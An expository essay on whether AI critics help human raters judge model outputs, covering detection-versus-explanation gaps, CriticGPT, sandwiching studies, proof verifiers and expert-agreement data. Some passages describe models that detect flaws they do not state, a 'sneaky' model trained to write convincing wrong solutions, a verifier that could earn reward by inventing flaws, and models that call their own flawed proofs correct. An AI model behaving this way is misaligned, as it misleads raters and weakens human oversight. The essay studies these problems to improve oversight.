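The rule for accepting answers also requires the critic to describe every serious flaw. Saunders and colleagues tested this by comparing a model's ability to detect flawed answers with its ability to explain what is wrong with them.

The researchers had trained the model to answer yes or no when asked whether an answer contains flaws, and they used the probability of "yes" to measure detection. They then compared the quality of the answers kept by two methods of choosing between two answers to the same question. The detection method keeps the answer with the lower probability of "yes". In the explanation method, the model writes an objection to each answer, a person judges whether each objection is valid and how severe it is, and the method keeps the answer with the less severe valid objection. If detection picks better answers, the model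 has detected flaws, or signs of flaws, that its objections leave out.

They ran the comparison on summaries and on artificial tasks where a program could check both the answers and the objections:

| Task | What an objection names | Which method picked better answers |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | A flaw in the summary | Detection |
| 3-SAT (choosing true or false for each variable so that a list of conditions all hold) | A condition that fails | Detection |
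| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Explanation |
| Multiple-choice questions on a text | A question with the wrong answer | Explanation |

Explanation can outperform detection because it gets outside help. Suppose the model only vaguely suspects that a sum is wrong and guesses that the error is in the third digit. The program checks the guess and discards it if it is wrong, so a wrong guess does no harm. The detection method has no such check. Saunders and colleagues consider this outside check a real advantage of having a person in the loop, and critique assistance relies on the same advantage.

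For summaries, the gap stayed about the same as models got larger. OpenAI concluded in its announcement that models "know about" some problems that they can't or don't put into words, and called closing the gap an important priority. If the gap is real, raters who see no convincing objection may wrongly conclude that a summary is fine.

Some of the gap may not come from hidden knowledge of flaws. Saunders and colleagues point out that the model might predict a flaw without having found one, by recognising the writing style of a contractor whose summaries tend to be poor. No critic could turn that prediction into a useful objection.

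The researchers also tried the two methods without a person, on pairs of one honest and one misleading summary. The model identified the honest summary more reliably by directly estimating whether each summary was flawed than by estimating how good its best objection to each one was. Sampling more objections narrowed the gap, but the gains seemed to level off before closing it. The researchers suspect that the model rated nitpicks as more helpful than objections about severe flaws, which would make its best objection a poor guide to the better summary.

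McAleese and colleagues returned to the question in 2024, using code. They took the classifiers they had trained to spot altered code and looked at the tenth of cases where the largest one was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the planted bug in about 54% of these, so they can explain flaws that a detector misses. The team concluded that a detector is a poor measure of what a model knows. This makes the 2022 gap look less like a limit on what critics can do, though neither study repeated the comparison on summaries with a critic trained by reinforcement learning.

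Larger models seem to be better critics, even though their summaries are harder to criticise. Raters found no flaw in over 30% of the largest models' summaries, compared with less than 15% for the weakest, yet larger models were better at finding the flaws in their own summaries. If this trend continued, critics would keep pace with the models they check. Saunders and colleagues say they have no strong reason to think the trend is fundamental, and that reinforcement learning on both the answers and the critiques might change it.

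### Rewriting answers with the help of objections

An objection that contains real information should help a model improve an answer as well as help a person judge it. Saunders and colleagues compared summaries that a model rewrote with and without first reading one of its own objections. The objections seemed to help only when the researchers sampled several and used the one that the model rated most helpful. Small models gained little or nothing from either kind of rewriting.

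This is weak evidence for the view. The results were noisy, and generating eight new summaries and keeping the one the model rated least open to criticism worked about as well for similar computation. Rewriting a summary eight times without using objections and keeping the best version may have worked even better.

Later work suggests that whether the gain carries over depends on the quality of the critiques. *Intent-Aware Schema Generation And Refinement For Literature Review Tables* (2025) is about models that choose the columns for a table comparing research papers, then revise their choice in response to critiques. Critiques from a model helped less than the "oracle" critiques used as the benchmark. To find out why, one of the researchers read 25 of the model's critiques. Six were generic remarks that could have applied to any table, and five looked right but rested on faulty reasoning.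 A human rater can easily skip the generic remarks, but the faulty reasoning could mislead her.

In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) had people write the critiques instead of a model. A model drafts a detailed description of a video, trained people critique it, and the model revises until they are satisfied. The team reports that this produced more accurate descriptions in less time than having people edit the text by hand. When they trained models on the results, performance depended on whether the critiques were accurate, complete and constructive, meaning that they included a way to fix the problem. They rate the critiques in the dataset that OpenAI released with the 2022 study as worse than their own on all three. The 2022 critic learned from that dataset, so its critiques may have the same weaknesses. But a rater may need less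 from a critique than a model that has to rewrite the text. To give the Azerbaijan summary a lower score, she only has to know that the line about judges is wrong.

### CriticGPT on answers rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues ran the only test of their critic outside code. They had CriticGPT critique a large share of the ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. They ran CriticGPT without its search procedure, and this version made fewer objections but was more often right about them. When a critique claimed a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these reviews, the person said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate run without critiques, a second rater gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

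These figures lend some support to the view. The researchers had trained the critic almost entirely to criticise Python code, yet it found hundreds of problems in other kinds of answers that a person had rated as perfect. They conclude that critics generalise beyond code.

The 24% and the 6% are shares of different things, so they don't show that the critic made raters four times as good at finding errors. The 6% covers "flawless" answers in general, and the 24% covers only those in which the critic had claimed a problem. If the critic flagged a share f of the answers, reviewers with critiques found a serious problem in 0.24 × f of all the answers, which equals 0.06 when f is 25%. McAleese and colleagues don't report f. If the critic had flagged 100 out of 1,000 answers, reviewers would have found problems in 24, while a second rater who read all 1,000 without help would have found problems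 in 60. If it had flagged 500, reviewers would have found problems in 120.

The flagged answers were probably also worse than average to begin with, since a critic is meant to pick out bad answers. If raters without critiques would have marked down 15% of the flagged answers (an invented figure), reading the critiques would have raised the rate from 15% to 24%, much less than a fourfold increase. A test would give half the reviewers the flagged answers with critiques and the other half the same answers without them. McAleese and colleagues describe no such comparison.

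No one checked the new ratings against a reliable reference either. The reviewer saw the critic's objection while deciding whether the first rater was wrong, so a false but convincing objection would have counted as a success. Some of the "flawless" answers may have been factual, with errors a reviewer could look up, and others may have been advice or creative writing. The paper doesn't break the 24% down by type of task, or even separate code from the rest, so code may account for a disproportionate share of the problems found.

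The result better supports using critiques to choose which answers to check again. Reviewers who read only what the critic flagged judged about one answer in four to have a serious problem, compared with about one in seventeen in a second look at "flawless" answers without critiques. This saves a lot of paid time even if the critiques themselves persuaded nobody of anything new. McAleese and colleagues also found that starting with the critiques their reward model scored highest raised the chance of catching a problem and lowered the rate of false objections.

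## Two doubts: vaguer flaws, and what the rater already knows

Critics may have helped with code because competent people can agree on what is wrong with a program. If so, critics should help less with essays and advice. Or the subject may matter little, and a model's help may be useful mainly when the rater knows things the model doesn't. Some evidence supports each doubt.

### Code as a special case

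McAleese and colleagues give three reasons for choosing code: OpenAI hoped to build a model that would do AI safety research, which involves a lot of programming; fewer bugs in model-written code would be useful immediately; and code is "crisp". Their data on how often raters agree are the best argument that code is a special case, though they don't claim that it is.

When two raters assessed the same critique, they agreed most on whether it pointed out a particular bug, if they had a description of that bug. They agreed less on whether it contained nitpicks or left anything out. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially for ordinary ChatGPT code that had low ratings but no careful bug description. They agreed much more on this when the code had a planted bug that came with a description.

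Critics learn from these rankings, so disagreement between raters can make the critic worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect that this is why critics trained without planted bugs did so much worse. On their account, raters ranked the critiques less consistently, so the reward model learned less and the critic trained against it was weaker. They didn't test this explanation.

Contractors can also plant clear flaws in prose, such as a false date in a biography. A weak argument in an essay is harder to plant because some careful readers won't find it weak. A developer who wants a critic for essays must therefore ask raters to rank critiques without a known flaw for reference, and raters disagreed on such rankings even for code.

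The limits that Saunders and colleagues admit also matter more outside code. Two raters who want different things from an answer will confirm different objections to it, so they can reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. Some objections, such as those about the economics of climate change, are as hard to judge as the answer itself.

In the summary study, raters agreed no more about objections than about answers, which suggests that objections are not much easier to judge. But this is weak evidence about whether raters can tell a valid objection from a false one, because choosing the more helpful of two valid objections is partly a matter of taste.

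One problem with using the agreement data against critique assistance for prose is that the raters who disagreed were judging code. Agreement was higher where there was a written description of a known flaw, and people can write one for a summary or a medical answer too. But the planted bugs were also more severe than the natural ones, so the description may not explain all of the difference.

Saunders and colleagues also suggest that critics could help when raters' preferences differ. A good critic would let each rater pick out the objections she cares about without having to find them all herself. It might also bring raters closer to agreement by pointing out something that some of them missed, such as a slur they didn't recognise.

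### How far experts agree about long answers

If agreement depends on the subject, it should fall as subjects become less factual. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) has data on this from 5,651 comparisons of research reports. Three experts from a pool of 16 judged each pair, without help from a critic, and any two of them picked the same report 71.4% of the time. The study also gives a figure called kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

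κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who choose at random between two reports agree half the time, so 71.4% gives a kappa of about 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa differed by topic:

| Topic | Kappa | Agreement this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 75% |
| Science and technology | 0.476 | 74% |
| Daily life | 0.371 | 69% |
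| Arts | 0.348 | 67% |

(The last column assumes 50% chance agreement in every topic.)

The order is the one that the crispness argument predicts, but the gap between law and the arts is only about eight points. How much that matters depends on why the experts disagree. Suppose that one report in each pair really is better and that each expert independently recognises it with probability p. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

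agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 75% then means that a single expert is right about 85% of the time, and agreement of 67% means about 79%. A majority vote of three experts in law would be right about 94% of the time, and so would a vote of five in the arts. If experts disagree only because they make mistakes, a developer just needs a few more ratings for a vaguer subject. But if experts disagree about the arts because they value different things, no number of votes will produce a right answer, and a critic could at best pull raters towards one set of values. We can't tell from the agreement rate which case we are in, because it is the same in both.

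Reference answers seem to help with prose as bug descriptions did with code. In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) had annotators compare paragraph-length answers to questions in fields from history to engineering, using an expert-checked reference answer and with ties allowed. Pairs of annotators reached a kappa of about 0.65, well above the figure for research reports. But the two studies differ in other ways. The answers in *LFQA-E* were probably easier to compare than research reports, and annotators had to reach 90% consistency on a practice set before they could start. Even with a reference, three judges with doctorates matched the final labels only 79.9% of the time on average.

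The question that raters answer may matter as much as the subject. *MATRI* (2026) describes an AI assistant for maternal health whose answers experts rated on several scales. On the same 59 informational answers, the experts' weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.45 for correctness and 0.14 for communication quality. These figures are rough because only 43 of the answers had more than one rater.

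Examiners have long faced this problem. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and models grade written legal answers, notes that no answer key can list every acceptable answer to a law exam. Some graders in Germany nonetheless use a binding sheet that fixes how much each part of the expected solution is worth, which narrows the spread between their grades. A critique might likewise replace "how good is this?" with a few narrower questions. But an examiner who knows the law decides what goes on the grading sheet, while a critic may raise false objections or miss the main flaw.

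### The rater's own knowledge

Suppose an assistant tells a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, to take ibuprofen for a sore knee, and a critic objects that the combination raises the risk of bleeding. A pharmacist can confirm this, but an accountant can only decide whether to believe it. The flaw is as clear-cut as a bug in code, yet only the pharmacist can check the objection, as the method intends. On this view, the rater's knowledge matters more than whether the task is code or prose. Knowledge the model lacks matters most, because a rater without any can add little by overruling the model.

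The main evidence comes from a study of a different kind of help, free conversation with a chat model. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used a design called sandwiching, where the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experimenters compare the results with answers known to be right.

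The experiment used two sets of four-option questions. MMLU consists of exam questions from school to professional level. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each of these questions, too little to read the story, while the model had the full text. Participants answered 100 questions with the model and then another 100 without it. They could restart the conversation at any time and saw the correct answer after each question.

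| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 written-out attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person talking with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people who each talked with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Bowman and colleagues report that people with the model beat both people alone and the model alone by wide margins. On exam questions, participants learned to trust the model's facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation in between to see whether the model contradicted itself. On the stories, participants asked for a quotation and looked it up in the text. They found the model less helpful on questions of interpretation, where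 it tended to make things up, which fits the worry about vaguer flaws.

Participants also became more confident, sometimes wrongly. When the four-person vote on an exam question reached the highest possible confidence, the answer was still wrong 19% of the time.

The figures leave out one of the five original participants in each task, who did far better than the others without the model. The researchers dropped these two people because the design requires participants who lack knowledge or skills that the model has. Without help, one scored 84% on the exam questions and the other scored 89% on the stories, both higher than the vote of four assisted people on the same task. The researchers couldn't fully rule out cheating, but they thought the two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. If so, a developer might gain more by finding a rater who knows the subject than by giving an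 ordinary rater a model to talk to.

### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

Recchia and colleagues doubt that careful questioning explains the participants' success on exam questions. They suggest a simpler rule of answering the question yourself if you know the answer and accepting the model's answer if you don't.

A rough calculation shows how far this rule could go. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses among the four options on the rest. Her accuracy alone is k + (1 − k)/4, which equals the observed 57.2% when k is about 0.43. If she copies the model's answer whenever she doesn't know, and the model is right a share m of the time, her accuracy becomes

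k + (1 − k) × m = 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

The participants scored 75.4%, which they could have reached without checking anything the model told them. The calculation assumes that the model is as accurate on the questions a participant doesn't know as on the others. It is probably less accurate on them, since questions that are hard for people tend to be hard for the model too, so the real participants may have added something. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, and the participants scored 76.8%.

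Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of the rule in the original conversations and in a replication. On exam questions, participants who answered correctly sent an average of 4.5 messages, and those who answered wrongly sent 5.6. In the replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In both datasets, people who went beyond one turn were significantly less likely to be right, and so were people who restarted the conversation, a technique participants had recommended. One would expect this if people mostly answered from memory or took the model's first reply. On the stories, the number of messages made no significant difference.

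The pattern fits the rule but doesn't prove it, because people probably talk longer about questions they find hard. Suppose a participant with no idea of the answer questions the model at length and raises her chance of being right from 25% to 60%. The conversation has helped her a lot, but she still does worse than someone who knew the answer and sent no messages. The original data also consist of 399 answers from only four people. A better test would randomly limit some participants to a single message.

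If the rule does explain the gain, the gain should shrink as models improve. In the calculation above, the person's lead over the model alone is k × (1 − m), which is about 18 points when the model is right 57% of the time and about 2 points when it is right 95% of the time. She may even do worse than the model alone. If she is right on 90% of the questions she feels sure about and the model is right on 95% of them, trusting herself on those questions lowers her accuracy. Recchia and colleagues expect the human advantage to fade for this reason. In their first experiment, on subjects that few participants knew, people with a model did slightly worse than the model alone.

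They also cite Vaccaro and colleagues' (2024) review of 106 experiments, which points the same way. When people were better at a task than the AI, the two together usually did better than either alone. When the AI was better, the pair usually did worse than the AI alone. The review covers human-AI teamwork in general, so it is indirect evidence about critiques.

### Both views against the results so far

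Raters found planted flaws in summaries more often when they had a critic, so the gain isn't confined to code. But this doesn't refute the crispness argument, because a planted flaw in a summary is crisp too. It could still be true that critics help with crisp flaws in any subject and do little for vaguer ones.

A clear-cut flaw isn't enough for critiques to help, either. The competition programs had clear-cut bugs, but the critics couldn't find them, and the critiques didn't significantly help raters. Whether raters can check an objection matters only if the critic has found the real flaw.

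That result also fits the view that knowledge is what counts, since neither the rater nor the critic knew what was wrong. But it is easy to explain a failure afterwards by pointing to something the rater didn't know. To test the view properly, researchers would have to measure what raters know before showing them any objections.

The reading questions are harder for this view to explain. The model had the whole story and the participants had five minutes, so they can't have known much about the story that the model didn't. They still beat the model's best score by about ten points. One likely reason is that they could ask for a quotation and check it against the text. This is the part of Bowman and colleagues' study closest to critique assistance, because the model tells people where to look and they judge what they find. Whether a critique helps may therefore depend on whether the rater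 can check it in the time she has, from memory or from a document. A critic's objection to an essay may not help because there is no fact to check, and its objection about warfarin may not help because the accountant can't check it.

### What the evidence has to decide

The first question is whether critics find the real flaw, because all the later steps depend on it. Results on competition programs suggest that critics may miss the flaw when a problem is hard, and nitpicks can hide this by making a critique look thorough. Mathematics and expert questions are good places to test this, since a specialist can often say exactly where an answer goes wrong.

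It is also unclear whether raters' ability to check an objection depends on how crisp the flaw is or on what they already know. If it depends on crispness, even experts should struggle with objections to an essay. If it depends on knowledge, experts should do well and other people should struggle even with crisp flaws. An experiment to test this would have to include false objections.

To show that assistance improves verdicts, a study needs assisted raters to beat raters working alone. They also need to beat the model's own verdict, because on the exam questions people could have gained 18 points by copying the model whenever they were unsure.

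Better verdicts also have to produce a better model when a developer trains on them. McAleese and colleagues point out that critics may remove some human biases from the ratings and add new ones. A bias that a critic passes on to every rater won't average out across raters as random mistakes do.

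## Mathematics and expert answers: whether critics find the real error

Mathematicians rarely disagree for long about whether one line of a proof follows from another, but a specialist can still take hours to confirm an error. The amount of work depends on whether she is checking a final answer, a single step or a whole proof.

### Answers, steps and proofs

A final answer is the easiest part of a solution to check, because a rater or a short program only has to compare it with the correct answer. To check a step, the rater has to decide whether it follows from the lines above. To check a whole proof, the rater has to check every step and also whether the argument covers all the cases and reaches the intended claim.

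Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can reach the right answer through flawed logic or lucky mistakes. Many tasks, such as proving a theorem, have no final number to check.

Here is a short invented proof of a false claim about whole numbers.

Claim: if 12 divides n², then 12 divides n.

1. Since 12 divides n², both 3 and 4 divide n².
2. Since 3 is prime and divides n × n, 3 divides n.
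3. In the same way, 4 divides n × n, so 4 divides n.
4. Since 3 and 4 have no common factor, their product, 12, divides n.

Suppose a critic raises two objections. The first is that step 3 fails because 4 isn't prime: if n is 6, 4 divides 36 but not 6. The second is that step 4 fails because two numbers can both divide n without their product dividing it: 4 and 6 both divide 12, but 24 doesn't.

The first objection is true. A rater can confirm it in seconds, and the same example refutes the claim, since 12 divides 36 but not 6. The second objection is false, although its statements about 4, 6 and 12 are correct. Step 4 relies on 3 and 4 having no common factor, but 4 and 6 do have one. A rater has to know this rule or work it out to reject the false objection, which takes more knowledge than confirming the true one. If she accepts the false objection and overlooks the true one, she still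 reaches the right verdict, but for the wrong reason.

Suppose the claim were instead "if 12 divides n², then 6 divides n", and the proof had a fifth step, "12 divides n, so 6 does too". The claim would be true, but the proof would still depend on step 3, which is wrong. A rater who checked only the conclusion would pass the proof, and she wouldn't find a counterexample because there isn't one.

Checking is slower in research mathematics. A step may use a theorem from another paper, and the reader has to look up its conditions and work out whether they hold. If they don't, the flaw is as definite as the one in step 3, but only a few specialists may be able to confirm it. Other objections are less clear-cut. If a critic says that a step needs more justification, one reader may see a serious gap and another may see an obvious detail that the writer omitted. Shao and colleagues allow for this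 in their marking scheme, which gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or missing details, and 0 for a fatal error or critical gap.

### Marking steps and writing solutions that are easier to check

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to check the steps of a solution rather than its final answer. People marked individual steps of model-written solutions to competition problems as right or wrong, and the team released 800,000 of these labels. According to Recchia and colleagues, a model trained with feedback on steps solved 78% of the test questions, substantially more than one trained with feedback on final answers. The study shows that labels on steps are worth collecting, but it doesn't test whether a critic helps people label them more accurately.

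Later models have learned to find wrong steps themselves. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, report scores on ProcessBench, a test of this skill that uses four sets of problems:

| Model | School problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH) | OlympiadBench | OmniMATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on Lightman and colleagues' labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
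| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-PRM | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 59.4 | 46.7 | 43.0 |

(Scores are out of 100.)

Every model in the table does worse on olympiad problems than on school problems, by 16 to 40 points on the last set. Raters probably need the most help on the hard problems, where these models are weakest. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the drop is out of date, but stronger critics would probably also do worse on harder problems. The first two models only give each step a score, so they could show a rater where to look but not what is wrong.

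Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to make the answer itself easier to check. They trained a "helpful" model to write correct solutions to school mathematics problems, a "sneaky" model to write convincing but incorrect ones, and a third model to tell the two kinds of solution apart. People then judged solutions under time limits. By Recchia and colleagues' account, this training made solutions easier to check than training for correctness alone did, with a modest loss of accuracy. The raters saw no critique, so the result is about how solutions are written. It suggests that part of the difficulty of checking comes from the answer, and that a developer can reduce it before involving a critic.

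### A second check that each objection is real

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model to criticise whole proofs. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them as 1, 0.5 or 0. They then trained a verifier, which is a critic that lists the issues in a proof and ends with a score. At first, apart from a check on its format, its reward depended only on how close its score s′ came to the expert's score s:

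R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier can earn this reward without finding the real error. Suppose the expert gives the proof about 12 a score of 0. A verifier that also gives 0 earns the full reward whether it raises the true objection to step 3 or the false objection to step 4. A verifier can therefore learn to give accurate scores while inventing the flaws it cites.

The team closed the loophole with what they call meta-verification. Mathematicians scored a set of the verifier's analyses for whether the issues exist and justify the score, and the team used these marks to train a second model, the meta-verifier. The verifier's reward became a product of three numbers:

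R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the verifier follows the required layout and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's mark for the analysis. The verifier that wrongly objected to step 4 should now get an R_meta of 0 and no reward, even though its score for the proof was right.

The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy in predicting the experts' scores stayed the same. Measuring only score accuracy would have missed this improvement, which would benefit raters who read the analyses. However, the quality figures come from the meta-verifier, which also supplied part of the reward, so the verifier may have learned to satisfy that model as well as to find real flaws. Having mathematicians grade the analyses would show how much of the gain is real.

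The team also used the verifier's analyses to help human reviewers, much as critique assistance proposes. Labelling proofs became slower as the problems got harder and the errors subtler, so they sampled several analyses of each proof and gave them to the reviewers as a list of possible issues. They concluded that having more analyses makes it more likely that one catches a real flaw, and that checking an issue is easier than finding one from scratch. Critique assistance depends on the second conclusion, but in their account of the labelling they don't compare these reviewers with reviewers who worked alone.

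The second check matters once a critic makes many attempts, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose each analysis of a flawed proof has a 10% chance of catching the flaw. The chance that at least one of 64 independent analyses catches it is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or 99.9%. Now suppose each analysis of a sound proof has a 5% chance of raising a false objection. The chance that at least one of 64 does so is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 96%. A rater who saw every objection would therefore see at least one to nearly every proof, sound or flawed. Real analyses aren't independent, because they come from the same model and tend to miss the same things, so some flaws would go undetected in all 64.

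Shao and colleagues later automated this filter. The verifier writes n analyses of a proof. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports an issue m times, and the analysis counts only if most of the checks confirm it. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no analysis reports a confirmed issue, the proof gets a 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. The team reports that its labels "aligned well with expert judgments" but gives no figure.

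Mathematicians graded the model's final proofs by hand. The model had kept a pool of candidate proofs for each problem, with 64 analyses of each proof, and revised them for up to 16 rounds or until one passed all 64 analyses. The experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and they gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 analyses, and on the other problems the model typically identified the real issues in its own proofs. This is the best evidence here that a critic can find real errors in written proofs. However, it covers only contest problems with known solutions, and the experts graded only the highest-scoring proofs, so the results don't show how often the verifier rejects a sound proof or misses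 a flaw in an ordinary one.

When the team prompted a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the model tended to claim the proof was correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. This is a reason to use a separately trained critic rather than ask a model to add a list of doubts to its own answer.

None of these studies compared how accurately raters judge proofs with and without a critic's objections, though other studies may have done so. Lightman and colleagues' labellers had no critic, Kirchner and colleagues changed the solutions rather than giving raters a critic, and DeepSeek had no comparison group for the reviewers who saw its verifier's analyses. On this evidence, critics can find real errors in proofs, but it is unknown how much they improve raters' verdicts.

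### 722 manuscripts in one day

The number of proofs that need checking has grown much faster than the number of people who can check them. In July 2025, three former medallists graded an OpenAI model's olympiad proofs by hand, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. The article also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on grading proofs for training: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." By February 2026 the proofs were about research problems, and OpenAI shared attempts at ten of them in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), noting that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

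On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. If a specialist needed one working week to check each family (an invented figure), one person would need more than seven years to check all 372.

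OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. A wrong sign is about as clear-cut as a flaw can be, yet this one got through whatever checking the company had done before publication. One correct early objection to the first manuscript would have saved readers from studying all three.

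Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it discovered the issues in an internal audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. If the experts found it, human checking worked unusually fast in this case. Either way, the episode wouldn't tell us much about the other manuscripts, because the errors that people find within a day are probably the easy ones.

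Specialists struggled to decide what to read. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found seven relevant. Only one of those seven had a machine-checked proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut said that just going through the abstracts was overwhelming. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be right or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

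In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The colleague could hardly have judged objections to it either. The same writer asked ChatGPT about the results, and it called at least one of the prominent ones "a serious hallucination". Unless such a verdict names a faulty step, the reader has nothing to check and can only defer to the model or ignore it.

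### What a machine-checked proof settles

Some of the manuscripts came with proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results have such a proof. According to a company representative cited by Fakti, OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

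If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file. A rater doesn't have to check the steps for missing cases or wrong signs, and any objection that a step of the formal proof is invalid must be false. In August 2026 OpenAI published the 249-page *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) notes that each result came with a formal proof that a machine can recheck. A reader who trusts the check can skip the proofs and read the formal statements.

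She still has to decide whether those statements match the paper's claims. Suppose a paper claims the false result about 12, while its Lean file proves only that if 12 divides n², then 6 divides n. Lean will accept the file because what it proves is true, but the paper's claim will still be false. The same problem can arise if a file defines a term more narrowly than mathematicians normally do. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that independent mathematicians still have to assess a result's assumptions and significance. A badly written paper can also remain hard to read even with a formal proof.

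A critic could help with the questions that remain, such as whether the formal proof establishes what the paper claims. A rater can confirm an objection like "The file proves divisibility by 6, but the paper claims 12" by reading two lines. Formalising a proof can also take models less time than one might expect. By OpenAI's figures, its model spent about 88 hours on its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, and 17 more on formalising and verifying it. Answers in medicine or law have no such check, because nobody can write a diagnosis or legal argument in a form that lets a computer confirm every step.

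### The same question in other subjects

Recchia and colleagues built *FindTheFlaws* to show whether a critic finds the error that experts found, in subjects where that usually takes an expert. They assembled its datasets in different ways:

| Subject | Where the errors came from | Who checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, with some physics, engineering, computing and finance (95 questions) | GPT-4 planted an error in a correct solution | The researchers |
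| Graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics (191 questions) | GPT-4 drafted a deceptive solution, and specialists edited most of the drafts | 20 specialists, 17 with doctorates |
| Medicine (222 questions) | GPT-4 made its own mistakes on exam questions | Two clinicians per question |
| Code (648 problems) | GPT-4 planted bugs in half of the programs and wrote arguments for and against every program | Two programmers per problem |
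| Law (10 questions), surgery (55) and Lojban (48) | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made mistakes while arguing for each of two answers | Two experts per sentence, or three for law |

For the science set, specialists were asked to write errors that would fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet. The medical errors are the most natural, but the researchers deliberately selected hard questions, so that GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong. The Lojban questions ask which of two sentences is grammatical.

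The datasets mostly contain clear-cut flaws because the researchers left out many of the others. In law, surgery and Lojban, they didn't score sentences that only one expert thought flawed, which made up 16% to 20% of the total. In surgery, this removed 479 sentences, while both experts found flaws in 598, so the experts disagreed on nearly half of the sentences that at least one of them thought flawed. *FindTheFlaws* can measure how well models find errors that experts agree on, but not how they do on disputed sentences, which a rater of medical answers would also meet.

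Each model had two tasks. It had to say whether a solution (or, in law, surgery and Lojban, a sentence) was correct or flawed, and to identify the error if there was one. The researchers scored the first task with F1, treating the correct solutions as the ones to pick out. For the second, a version of Claude judged whether the model's description matched the expert's. These are the best results from any model tested:

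| Subject | Correct or flawed: best model (F1) | Correct or flawed: people (F1) | Naming the error: best model | Naming the error: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Science | 0.80 | – | 69% | – |
| Mathematics and related subjects | 0.87 | – | 87% | – |
| Arguments about code | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
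| Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |

The models date from May 2025 or earlier, with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 among the strongest. Critics available in late 2026 would probably do better. The human figures are for one clinician in medicine and a majority vote of three in surgery, and the surgical figure for naming errors is based on only 39 flawed sentences.

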